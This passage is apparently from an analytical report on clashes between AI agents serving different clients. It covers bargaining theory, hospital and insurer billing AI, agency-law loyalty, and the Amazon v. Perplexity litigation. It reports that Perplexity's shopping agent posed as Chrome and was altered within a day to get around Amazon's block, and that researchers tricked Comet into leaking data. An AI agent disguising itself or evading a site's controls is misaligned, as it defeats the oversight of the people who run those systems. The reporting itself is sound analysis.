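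But Clifton and his co-authors argue that greater ability alone does not rule out damaging conflict. An AI may withhold what it knows because revealing it would also expose a weakness. For example, if the hospital's AI showed the firm its evidence of an infection, it might also reveal where the hospital has no sensors. Two AIs may also commit themselves to incompatible demands. If A commits to accepting no less than 70 and B commits to offering no more than 50, their ability to make binding commitments causes the fight. And an AI that valued harming its rival would not regard a fight as a waste.

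These arguments are theoretical, so they can't show how often agents would fail to agree. Experiments on contracts and mediators between AI agents give some evidence on that.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Clients can at least try to make bargaining failures less harmful. Tobias Baumann, who studies how future technology could cause suffering, proposed giving an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal about something that does not matter. In his example, the AI also wants to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. Someone who wants to extort money from the AI could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to hurt people, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody.

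The AI has to give in to the new threat just as readily as it would have to the old one. If it is less willing to pay, the extortionist will go back to threatening people. If it is more willing, it will lose more money than before.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In their model, people send representatives to play a game for them and may jointly change the instructions beforehand, for example by ruling out some moves or telling the representatives to value the outcomes differently. The change is safe if it never leaves any of the people worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game. This guarantee depends on the representatives playing two games with the same structure in the same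 way.

In the example with the asset worth 100, the clients could tell their AIs to settle any fight on copies of their machines. Each client would have the same chance of getting the asset as in a real fight, but the fight would cost each of them 1 instead of 15. The AIs would have to keep treating a fight as though it cost 15. They would then make the same offers and fail to agree just as often, but each failure would cost each client 14 less.

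It would be a mistake to let the AIs use the true cost, because fights would become more common even though each would cost less. In the earlier example, B makes the low offer as long as it puts the chance of a strong A below 57%. If fights cost only 1, that threshold rises to 95%.

Neither client can safely adopt this scheme without checking the instructions of the other's AI, and the client that loses on the copies has to hand over the real asset. A surrogate goal can reduce the damage when private information prevents a deal, but it doesn't solve the commitment problem.

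### Hospitals' billing AI against insurers' claims AI

In the United States, hospitals and insurers already use AI against each other in disputes over payment. A hospital's software listens to consultations, drafts notes and searches patients' records for diagnoses to bill. An insurer's software reviews the claims and may lower or refuse payment. According to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*, the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million.

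Each system serves one client, and their conflict is over a sum of money they could divide, which should make it a good case for bargaining. The AIs are not fully independent, though, since people still take part on both sides.

Insurers usually pay hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. A secondary diagnosis, a condition other than the main reason for the stay, can move the patient into a group with a higher payment. The dispute is about whether hospitals' AI finds real conditions that doctors used to overlook or adds diagnoses that make no difference to the patient's care.

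#### The insurers' two analyses

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for a group of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers with about 62 million members. They looked only at stays that hospitals could bill as either complex or simple. The share billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

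To estimate the cost, they compared actual spending with what the insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and they attributed about a fifth of that increase to more intensive coding without more care.

They then checked one diagnosis against treatment. Severe blood loss after childbirth can cause anaemia, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. The table gives the share of maternity stays with each entry on the claim.

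| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnoses grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital group where the share of stays with this diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. This is the most direct evidence of wrong diagnoses, but the insurer chose an extreme case and used its own doctor.

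Wennberg and colleagues estimated that the anaemia diagnosis added $22 million to maternity costs over the study period, but the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same figure for one year. The association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* gives a national estimate of about $2.3 billion, including at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

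In its second analysis, published in September 2026, the association examined hospital stays up to the end of 2025 and put the added cost at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% from early 2023 to late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not.

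The association represents insurers, which would pay less if regulators restricted this kind of billing. The March analysis did not compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. Wennberg and colleagues inferred the link from the timing, surveys of hospitals and announcements by software companies. The association's own staff were cautious about the cause in September. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, said that several factors contribute to more intensive coding (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Razia Hashmi, one of its vice presidents, said that some of the change might be correct coding but thought AI-assisted overbilling more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

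#### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the second analysis, argues that hospital patients really are sicker. The population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. A standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. Changes in coding guidelines may also have led doctors to report more specific diagnoses.

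The association also accuses some insurers of using software to reduce payments without reading the medical record, then often reversing the decision on appeal. It says several of the same insurers describe their members as sicker when doing so raises the insurers' own income. Hospitals are also a party to the dispute, but these complaints about insurers do not depend on whether hospitals overbill.

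An ageing population could explain a gradual rise everywhere, but not easily why anaemia diagnoses tripled in some hospitals and barely changed in others. Wennberg and colleagues chose the groups by their growth, which exaggerates the contrast. The hospitals where diagnoses grew fastest also started with half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases, but catching up would not explain why they finished well above the others. A count of transfusions also leaves out some treatment, because milder anaemia may need only iron.

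The insurers therefore have fairly good evidence that billing rose faster than care in some hospitals. Their evidence that AI caused this and their estimates of the total cost are weaker.

#### Outside assessments

The most detailed outside assessment is the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which draws on a private workshop with leaders of hospitals, insurers, software companies and federal agencies. The institute concluded that hospitals' use of AI is increasing billing and medical spending. Some of its evidence comes from the Blue Cross analysis in March, so the assessment is only partly independent. It also cites a hospital group that began billing more visits at the two highest levels after installing an AI notetaker, which raised revenue by an average of $1,004 per clinician a month. The example is closer to a test of AI itself, though the figures come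 from a report on one company's product.

Some participants described "bot wars" over prior authorization, the approval an insurer may require before treatment. The two sides' software keeps exchanging requests and replies. Each round costs an insurer $40–50 and a hospital or doctor $20–30, or about $70 in total. If AI halved the cost of each round but led to three rounds instead of one, the total would rise to $105. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

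Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, warned of an "administrative arms race", according to Bot Mutiny. He thought many of the new diagnoses were legitimate, but that others had no effect on the patient's care. Mehmet Oz, who runs the US government's Medicare agency, expects AI to raise billing costs at first and save money later, according to *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026).

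#### A need for bargaining or a failure of it

Hospitals and insurers already negotiate contracts that set the price of each type of stay, but their AI systems mostly don't bargain. One system submits a diagnosis, the other accepts or disputes it, and neither can offer to split the difference in return for quick payment. The case shows that being able to communicate easily does not produce deals by itself, even about something simple to divide. It is not evidence that AIs tried to reach a deal and failed.

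Fearon's first two reasons fit this case well. The hospital knows more about the patient and earns more if it describes the patient as sicker, while the insurer has the opposite incentive. Neither can easily commit to restraint. If a hospital billed more cautiously, it could not be sure the insurer would stop cutting payments, and an insurer that stopped cutting payments might receive more inflated claims.

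Some insurers have responded by cutting rates across the board, which can push more hospitals to adopt AI. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 for a simple stay and 14,000 for a complex one, and every hospital bills half its stays as complex, for an average of 12,000. Half the hospitals then adopt AI and raise their complex share to 70%. To bring its average cost back to 12,000, the insurer cuts all rates by 3.2%. Hospitals with AI now receive about 12,387 per stay and the others about 11,613, although neither group's patients have changed. The Peterson institute expects the hospitals that lose out to be disproportionately small, rural or independent.

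Letting the two AIs bargain could reduce paperwork, but it could hurt people outside the deal. A hospital and an insurer might quickly agree on higher payments and pass the cost on to employers and patients by raising premiums.

#### What a priority rule could have done

A first-notice rule would achieve little, because the hospital always files first. Ranking one side's decision above the other's would at least end the exchange. If the hospital's diagnosis stood until a person had read the record, insurers could no longer cut payments automatically, but hospitals' AI systems could keep adding diagnoses faster than anyone could check them. If the insurer's decision stood until an appeal succeeded, hospitals would pay for the insurer's mistakes. Either ranking would shift money from one side to the other without establishing whether the patient had anaemia.

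The clients could combine a temporary rule with a neutral decision. In the example above, the insurer would pay the undisputed 10,000 at once, and a reviewer accepted by both sides would decide about the other 4,000. The loser would pay a fee. If a doubtful diagnosis has a 20% chance of surviving review, claiming it gains the hospital 800 on average before any fee. The hospital has an 80% chance of owing the fee, so a fee above 1,000 would make the claim unprofitable.

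Other remedies would change what the two sides are fighting over. Wennberg and colleagues want clearer links between a billed diagnosis and objective signs or treatment. Participants in the Peterson workshop generally supported adjusting prices, for example when a practice's billing suddenly becomes more intensive. Hospitals, insurers and regulators would have to make these changes, because an AI that handles one claim at a time has no authority to rewrite the contract.

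## The case for leaving the decision to clients and courts

Priority rules and bargaining both let AI systems settle a clash themselves. A more cautious view is that the systems should stop and ask their clients. If a protective AI clashed with another client's AI over the same thing, it would take no further action against the other AI, report the clash to its own client and wait. The clients would then talk, consult their contract or go to court.

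The hospital's AI would keep guarding the machines in the wards, where the firm has no say, but it would leave the gateway open and send its evidence of infection to the hospital's duty engineer. The firm's AI would keep the alarms running and alert the firm. If the hospital's engineer and the firm's engineer disagreed, their managers would look at the contract, and a judge could decide later who pays.

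### A law above both clients

France and Turkey had to agree before an international court could rule on their dispute over the *Lotus*, and no legislature had the authority to rank their claims. When a hospital and a home-care firm are in the same country, either can sue without the other's agreement. The court can order the loser to pay or to stop, and officials can enforce the order. States developed comity and priority rules because no court or legislature had this kind of authority over them, so clients who are subject to such authority may not need the same rules.

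The prospect of a lawsuit can also change what a client-bounded AI does. If the gateway closes for an hour, the hospital loses 2 and the patients lose 200. If it stays open, the hospital loses 50. If *p* is the chance that a court later makes the hospital pay for all the patients' losses, the hospital loses 2 + 200*p* on average by closing the gateway, which is more than 50 when *p* exceeds 24%. The hospital's AI would then leave the gateway open, even though it gives no weight to the patients' losses themselves.

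American courts worked out principles for emergencies long before AI systems existed. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their sloop to a private island's dock. The owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. Vermont's highest court held that the emergency gave them a right to use the dock, so they could sue the owner. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a Minnesota dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The court found that the crew had acted sensibly but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage.

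The servant on the island was in much the same position as the hospital's AI, since he was guarding one client's property against strangers. The two judgments allow someone in danger to use another person's property but require them to pay for the damage. This resembles the emergency rule that clients could borrow from the child protection convention, and it applied without any prior agreement between the parties. However, the Ploofs won only the right to sue, long after they had lost the boat.

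### Who may give up a client's interest

Suppose the hospital's AI agrees to wait for the firm's filter. The hospital loses 15 units in the first hour, when it could have lost 2 by closing the gateway. The total loss is far lower, but the AI has accepted 13 extra units of loss for the hospital, and nobody at the hospital agreed to this.

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct require lawyers to let the client decide whether to settle a case. A lawyer who thinks an offer is excellent may argue for it, but must accept the client's refusal.

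The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law applies a similar principle to agents in general. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with their relationship. It may not act for the other side in a transaction or use confidential information for someone else's purposes. It must also stay within its authority, follow lawful instructions and pass on facts the principal would want to know. An AI that yielded to another AI without its client asking it to could break several of these duties at once. For example, if the hospital's AI showed the firm's AI its evidence of infection, it might both disclose the hospital's secrets and exceed its authority.

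A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, provided the agent obtains the consent in good faith, discloses the important facts and deals fairly. The hospital could therefore approve the filter, but only if its AI explained that the filter would cost more than closing the gateway.

The argument from loyalty applies only when the AI gives up something for the other client's sake. If resisting would start a series of lockouts and cost the hospital two machines, backing down serves the hospital. Loyalty doesn't always favour waiting, either. The institute's earlier restatement, from 1958, allowed agents who met an unforeseen emergency and could not reach their principal to do what they reasonably believed necessary to save the principal from substantial loss. A hospital AI that left a probably infected gateway open because nobody answered the phone might be failing its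 client.

An agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and an agent who wrongfully injures someone is personally liable, even when following orders. This liability gives human agents a reason to refuse such orders. An AI has no money to lose and cannot go to prison, so its designers have to build it to refuse.

### AI systems that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to commit a crime even if its principal ordered it to and nobody would find out. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A human henchman may hesitate out of conscience or fear of punishment, but an AI would have no such restraint unless its developers built one in.

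Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read ordinary legal texts and reason about them. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving the agents the rights of a person. The core duties would come from constitutional and criminal law.

Obeying the law would prevent some of the worst moves in a clash. The firm's AI, for example, would not be allowed to break into the hospital's network to restore the alarms. But obeying the law does not settle which of two lawful measures goes first. The agent also needs to know what the law is, and courts can disagree about that. After an AI shopping agent ran into Amazon's defences in 2025, two courts gave opposite answers five months apart.

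### What two developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for from everyone else it deals with. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it does not have to follow other agents' instructions and may treat an agent with suspicion once it is clearly hostile. At the gateway, the difficult judgement is whether an agent is clearly hostile.

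The constitution partly supports stopping to ask. It advises special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also says that waiting can waste a lot of time, and suggests alternatives such as asking a person a question while working on something else, or making choices that are easy to reverse.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Text that reaches the model from a tool or a document has no authority by default, so the hospital's AI would normally treat a request from the firm's AI as information, not an order. The model must not act illegally. It should avoid unnecessary side effects, tell the people it works for about significant ones, and stay within the agreed scope of action.

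Both documents therefore make the model answer to its own side while limiting what it may do to others. Neither contains a rule for conflicts between two agents with equally lawful claims. In a serious clash, a model following either document would naturally consult a person, who would have no rule for resolving the conflict either.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows what happens when such a conflict goes to court. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon wants agents in its store to identify themselves and to stay out if it refuses them. The conflict is between an agent that acts for one client and the defences of another. It is not a clash between two fully protective AIs, because the Assistant shops for its client more than it protects them, and people at both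 companies directed the main moves.

#### From a block to a lawsuit

Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, set out the company's account in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. When Amazon objected, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent shopping in customers' own accounts while presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

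Kaba also argued that Amazon was protecting its shoppers, because the agent might miss the best price or delivery option and outside researchers had shown that attackers could trick Comet into revealing data. Both sides therefore said they were acting for the shopper. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in a year, and an agent that goes straight to a product gives its user less reason to look at adverts.

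The letter, dated Friday 31 October, gave Perplexity until Monday afternoon to comply. Amazon sued the next day, Tuesday 4 November 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

#### The injunction that never took effect

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook's systems after Facebook told it to stop, even though the company had its users' permission. On the same reasoning, a shopper's consent could not authorise Perplexity's agent to enter Amazon's store. Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and to destroy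 the data they had collected, though she considered the question close.

Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, notes that stays kept the injunction from ever taking effect. The Assistant could therefore keep shopping during the appeal.

#### Who entered Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026, three appeals judges cancelled the injunction. Their decision depended on the word "access" in the CFAA, which applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges therefore asked who had accessed Amazon's computers before asking whether Amazon had given permission.

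Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how information travels between Amazon, the user's browser and Perplexity. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. Perplexity's Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The browser carries out those instructions from the user's machine, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

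The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not itself be accessing Amazon, because the law refers to a person and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". They distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They also drew on a case about a browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but both work through the user's machine.

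The CFAA is also a criminal law, and American courts read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken it, shoppers who used the Assistant might have been guilty of helping it do so. The judges were unwilling to create that risk for so many people without clearer wording from Congress. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon had not shown much harm either. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges thought the argument that the agent might choose a worse product or price was weak and abstract, and that Amazon's security concerns did not convince them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law, welcomed the decision as a win for users' control over their own information.

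#### How far the decision reaches

The judges assessed only who would probably win under two hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open claims for other kinds of wrong, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service.

An agent with a different design, such as one that contacts a shop directly from its maker's servers or acts with less direction from the user, could still expose its maker to liability under the CFAA. One product may therefore be legal and another illegal because of where the software runs, even if both do the same job for the same shopper.

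The decision also creates a problem for users, who may be the ones breaking the store's rules if they are the ones who enter it. The law professor Eric Goldman raised this in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, and saw no easy answer. Shoppers could face claims under terms they have never studied, but Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website owners need to be able to keep out attackers.

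#### Back to blocking

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Ten days later, Amazon began blocking a different agent, Meta's new assistant Muse. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

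*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to take its store out of Muse before blocking it, and Meta declined. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. On 21 September, Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. The court's decision depended on how Perplexity's system works, so a false statement about the system could weaken that decision.

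Muse may also test the limits of the August decision. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If its requests reach Amazon from there, Meta cannot argue that they come through the user's own computer, a fact that helped Perplexity. TechSpot says Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

The courts have so far settled only that a shopper who uses an agent like the Assistant is the person accessing the store under the two hacking laws. They have not decided whether Amazon must admit such agents or whether an agent may disguise itself to get past a block. Amazon can therefore keep improving its blocks, and the makers of agents can keep looking for ways around them, continuing the cycle that began in August 2025.

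Contract law may eventually stop unwanted data collection. LinkedIn tried and failed to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but it later won on its user agreement (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The case ended when the parties agreed to a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages.

### The time it takes to ask

The appeals decision came nine months after Amazon sued, while Perplexity had needed less than a day to get around Amazon's block. Courts can act faster. An American federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, and it normally lapses within 14 days. But even if an order came within two hours, the patients behind a closed gateway would already have lost 400.

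*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) responds to this delay with a proposal to build legal checks into the AI systems themselves. In this design, a register would link every AI agent to a legally responsible person, who could revoke the agent's authority. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal document setting out that authority, and software would check each act against the document and current law as the agent works.

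This would help the hospital's AI verify who controls an unknown account on the gateway and make it easier to trace responsibility afterwards. It would not settle the clash by itself, because if each document authorises its client's AI to act on the gateway, both measures pass the check. The clients would still have to write a priority rule into the documents. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and the design still needs to be tested in practice.

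Even with faster courts, the person who receives the reports would still be a bottleneck. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors in hospitals overrode between 49% and 96% of automated drug safety warnings. Many of those warnings were unimportant, so ignoring them was often sensible, but the habit also makes it easier to miss one that matters. Users of AI agents seem to develop similar habits. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent let it act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. An engineer who gets fifty reports of clashes a night would probably also have to watch for signs of trouble instead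 of reviewing every report.

Stopping can also do harm, and how much depends on whether the gateway is open or closed when the AIs stop. Suppose the filter is available but both AIs wait for a person to approve it. With the gateway open, the hospital loses 0.7 more per minute than it would with the filter in use. With it closed, the patients lose about 3.3 more per minute. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to answer, the hospital loses an extra 14 if the gateway is open, and the patients lose an extra 65 if it is closed.

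The two AIs therefore need at least one rule, fixed in advance, for what state to keep the gateway in while they stop and ask. If each returns it to the state it considers normal, their conflict resumes. Judges face the same problem when they decide whether to suspend an order during an appeal. The Ninth Circuit's stay gave Perplexity almost five months of access to Amazon's store.

The argument from a common law is also weaker when clients are in different countries, because there may be no court with power over both. Even well-established courts can obstruct each other. A dispute between English and European patent courts, for example, delayed the parties by months.

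### Consent given in advance

Clients can avoid some of this delay by deciding how to settle a clash before it occurs. Firms already do this when they name a court in a contract. In *The Bremen v. Zapata* (1972), an American company had hired a German one to tow its oil rig from Louisiana to Italy, under a contract that required disputes to be heard in London. A storm damaged the rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and the American company sued in Florida for $3.5 million. The US Supreme Court held that courts should enforce such clauses unless doing so would be unreasonable. The American company had agreed to give up its preferred court before either side knew what the dispute would be about.

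Agency law allows a principal to give an agent similar consent. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, a principal can approve a type of act in advance if such acts could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The American Bar Association's commentary on its rules for lawyers likewise lets a client authorise particular steps at the outset, and the lawyer need not ask again unless circumstances change materially.

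The hospital could consent in this way to the default waiver, under which its AI accepts the firm's filter if this adds no more than 10 to the hospital's loss. If the AI then yields, it is following its client's decision, so the objection about loyalty no longer applies. The engineer can consider the rule once, with time to think, instead of approving a hundred separate exceptions at night. Courts can still decide afterwards whether the AIs applied the rule correctly.

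This answers the argument from loyalty well for two organisations with their own lawyers, but less convincingly for individuals. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the US Supreme Court held two passengers from Washington state to a clause on their ticket that required them to sue in Florida, although they had never negotiated it. European Union law, by contrast, generally does not let a business hold a consumer to a choice of court made before the dispute arose. The firm's patients might not even see the agreement about the gateway, although they have the most to lose from it.

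Consent can also fail when the client changes its mind. The commentary for lawyers lets a client withdraw an advance authorisation at any time. If an engineer ordered the hospital's AI to break the agreement, a loyal AI would normally obey, and the hospital would pay damages later. O'Keefe's proposal would not necessarily prevent this, because breaking a contract is not usually a crime. Most hospitals would be reluctant to let their AI refuse such an order in an emergency.

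Perplexity also made an agreement in advance when it promised in November 2024 to keep its agents out of Amazon's store. Amazon says Perplexity kept that promise for less than a year.

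## Do the rules hold when no court stands above both sides?

Two American courts disagreed about Perplexity's shopping agent, and the appeals court's view prevailed because it was the higher court. Courts in different countries usually have no higher court in common that could stop them from issuing anti-suit injunctions against each other's cases.

### Injunctions and counter-injunctions

An anti-suit injunction binds a litigant and in theory leaves the foreign judge free to hear the case. But a company with money or staff in England will usually drop its foreign case if an English judge orders it to, because disobedience can lead to fines, seizure of assets or prison for its directors. The foreign judge then has no case to decide. To prevent this, the company may ask the foreign judge for an anti-anti-suit injunction, which forbids its opponent to seek or enforce the anti-suit injunction.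 In *Cook v Boston* (2022), an English court granted a limited anti-anti-anti-suit injunction.

English judges grant these orders when justice requires it, usually to protect their own proceedings or to stop an oppressive lawsuit. They must be very cautious out of comity, but less so if the parties had agreed to sue only in England, because the order then just enforces that agreement.

The practice began as a dispute between English courts. The Court of Chancery used to forbid people to enforce judgments they had won unfairly in the common-law courts, and the common-law judges resisted. King James I could settle it in Chancery's favour in 1616 because both sets of judges served him.

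### The ban within the European Union

Gregory Turner, a lawyer for a group of currency-exchange offices, moved from London to its Madrid office and soon resigned, complaining that his employer had tried to involve him in illegal conduct. He brought a claim in London and later won damages. Meanwhile, a company in the group sued him in Madrid for 85 million pesetas, about €510,000. The English Court of Appeal thought the Spanish lawsuit was meant to harass him and ordered the company to drop it.

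In *Turner v Grovit* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that courts in one member state may not issue injunctions to block cases in another, even if the party suing there is acting in bad faith. The judges relied on the trust that member states must place in one another's courts. They also pointed out that if two states allowed these injunctions, their courts might issue contradictory ones.

The court extended the ban in *West Tankers* (2009). A tanker had hit a jetty in Sicily that belonged to the company chartering the ship. The company's contract with the shipowner sent disputes to arbitration in London, but its insurers sued the shipowner in Italy anyway. An English court ordered them to stop. The Court of Justice held that the Italian court had to decide for itself whether the arbitration clause prevented the lawsuit.

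The ban removed one means of escalation, but it harmed people like Turner, who had to defend himself in Madrid against a claim that English judges considered abusive. The ban works because every member state's courts must follow the Court of Justice, and because the first-filed rule gives them another way to decide which court proceeds. Britain left this system at the end of 2020, so English courts can again issue injunctions against lawsuits in the EU.

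### The *Laker* injunctions

Laker Airways, a British airline that sold cheap transatlantic flights, collapsed in 1982. Its liquidator sued several competitors in a Washington court, accusing them of conspiring to destroy the airline. In January 1983, four European airlines among the defendants asked the High Court in London to stop the American case. The judge in Washington, Harold Greene, then forbade the remaining defendants to do the same.

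That summer, the British government also forbade British airlines to supply documents for the American case. In July, the Court of Appeal in London ordered Laker to drop its claims against British Airways and British Caledonian. Judge Wilkey upheld Greene's order in 1984, calling it purely defensive because it only preserved the American case, and calling the English injunction purely offensive.

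The House of Lords ended the deadlock four months later by lifting the English injunction. Laker's claim existed only under American law, so no court could hear it if the case in Washington stopped. Nobody had the power to order the English judges to give way. The defendants settled in 1985.

### Patent courts since 2020

A phone or a streaming service may use thousands of patents that are essential to a technical standard. The owners normally promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but the promise doesn't specify a price or which court should set it. Each patent covers only certain countries, while licences in this industry usually cover the whole world. A court hearing a case about one country's patents may therefore set a worldwide price, and several courts may do so at once.

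Samsung sued Ericsson in Wuhan, China, on 7 December 2020, and Ericsson sued in Texas four days later. On 25 December, the Wuhan court forbade Ericsson to seek a price or a sales ban elsewhere, or to ask another court for a counter-order. Three days later, a Texas judge granted Ericsson a counter-order anyway. In January, he also ordered Samsung to reimburse Ericsson for any fines from Wuhan, which removed most of the Chinese order's force. The companies settled in May 2021. Xiaomi had obtained a similar order in Wuhan against InterDigital, an American patent company, and courts in Delhi and Munich had countered it.

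The European Union complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about these Chinese orders in February 2022. A panel rejected its main claims, but arbitrators partly reversed that decision in July 2025. They held that a WTO member must not frustrate the way other members protect and enforce intellectual property, and that China's policy of granting such injunctions did. China had 90 days to comply.

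The arbitrators could rule because both governments had agreed to this form of appeal. Their decision supports a general rule against blocking another country's courts. But it took almost three and a half years, and Samsung and Xiaomi had both settled long before then. Companies also cannot bring WTO cases themselves.

### *Amazon v InterDigital*

Two months after the WTO decision, courts in England and the EU began a similar conflict. InterDigital accused Amazon of using its video patents in Prime Video and in devices such as the Fire TV. On 29 August 2025, Amazon asked the High Court in London to set worldwide licence terms, order InterDigital to grant the licence, and declare terms for a temporary licence until the trial.

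The temporary licence started the conflict. Comparative Patent Remedies' *The UPC and Munich Anti-Interim License Injunctions* (2025) explains that a patent owner who grants one can no longer ask other courts to block the licensee's products. An owner who refuses risks English judges calling it an unwilling licensor, which could count against it. Without telling Amazon, InterDigital therefore went to the Munich Regional Court and to the Mannheim division of the Unified Patent Court, which most EU countries share. On 26 and 30 September, the courts forbade Amazon to seek a temporary licence in London. Under the Unified Patent Court's order (2025), each day of disobedience could cost Amazon €250,000.

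#### The English counter-order

Meade (2025), the High Court judge in charge of Amazon's case, says in *Amazon.com, Inc & Ors v Interdigital VC Holdings, Inc & Ors* that he learned of the orders from a blog on 2 October. He called a hearing a week later to find out which parts of the case could continue. After some back and forth, InterDigital accepted that the orders did not cover the final licence terms. But five days later, its English solicitor gave evidence suggesting that a fast trial of those terms would circumvent the orders.

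On 20 October, with only Amazon present, Meade forbade InterDigital to ask any court in the world to stop the trial. He wrote that his order was neither hostile to the other courts nor retaliatory, and that he only wanted to keep things as they were until he could hear both sides. InterDigital could still sue Amazon for infringement.

#### The December rulings

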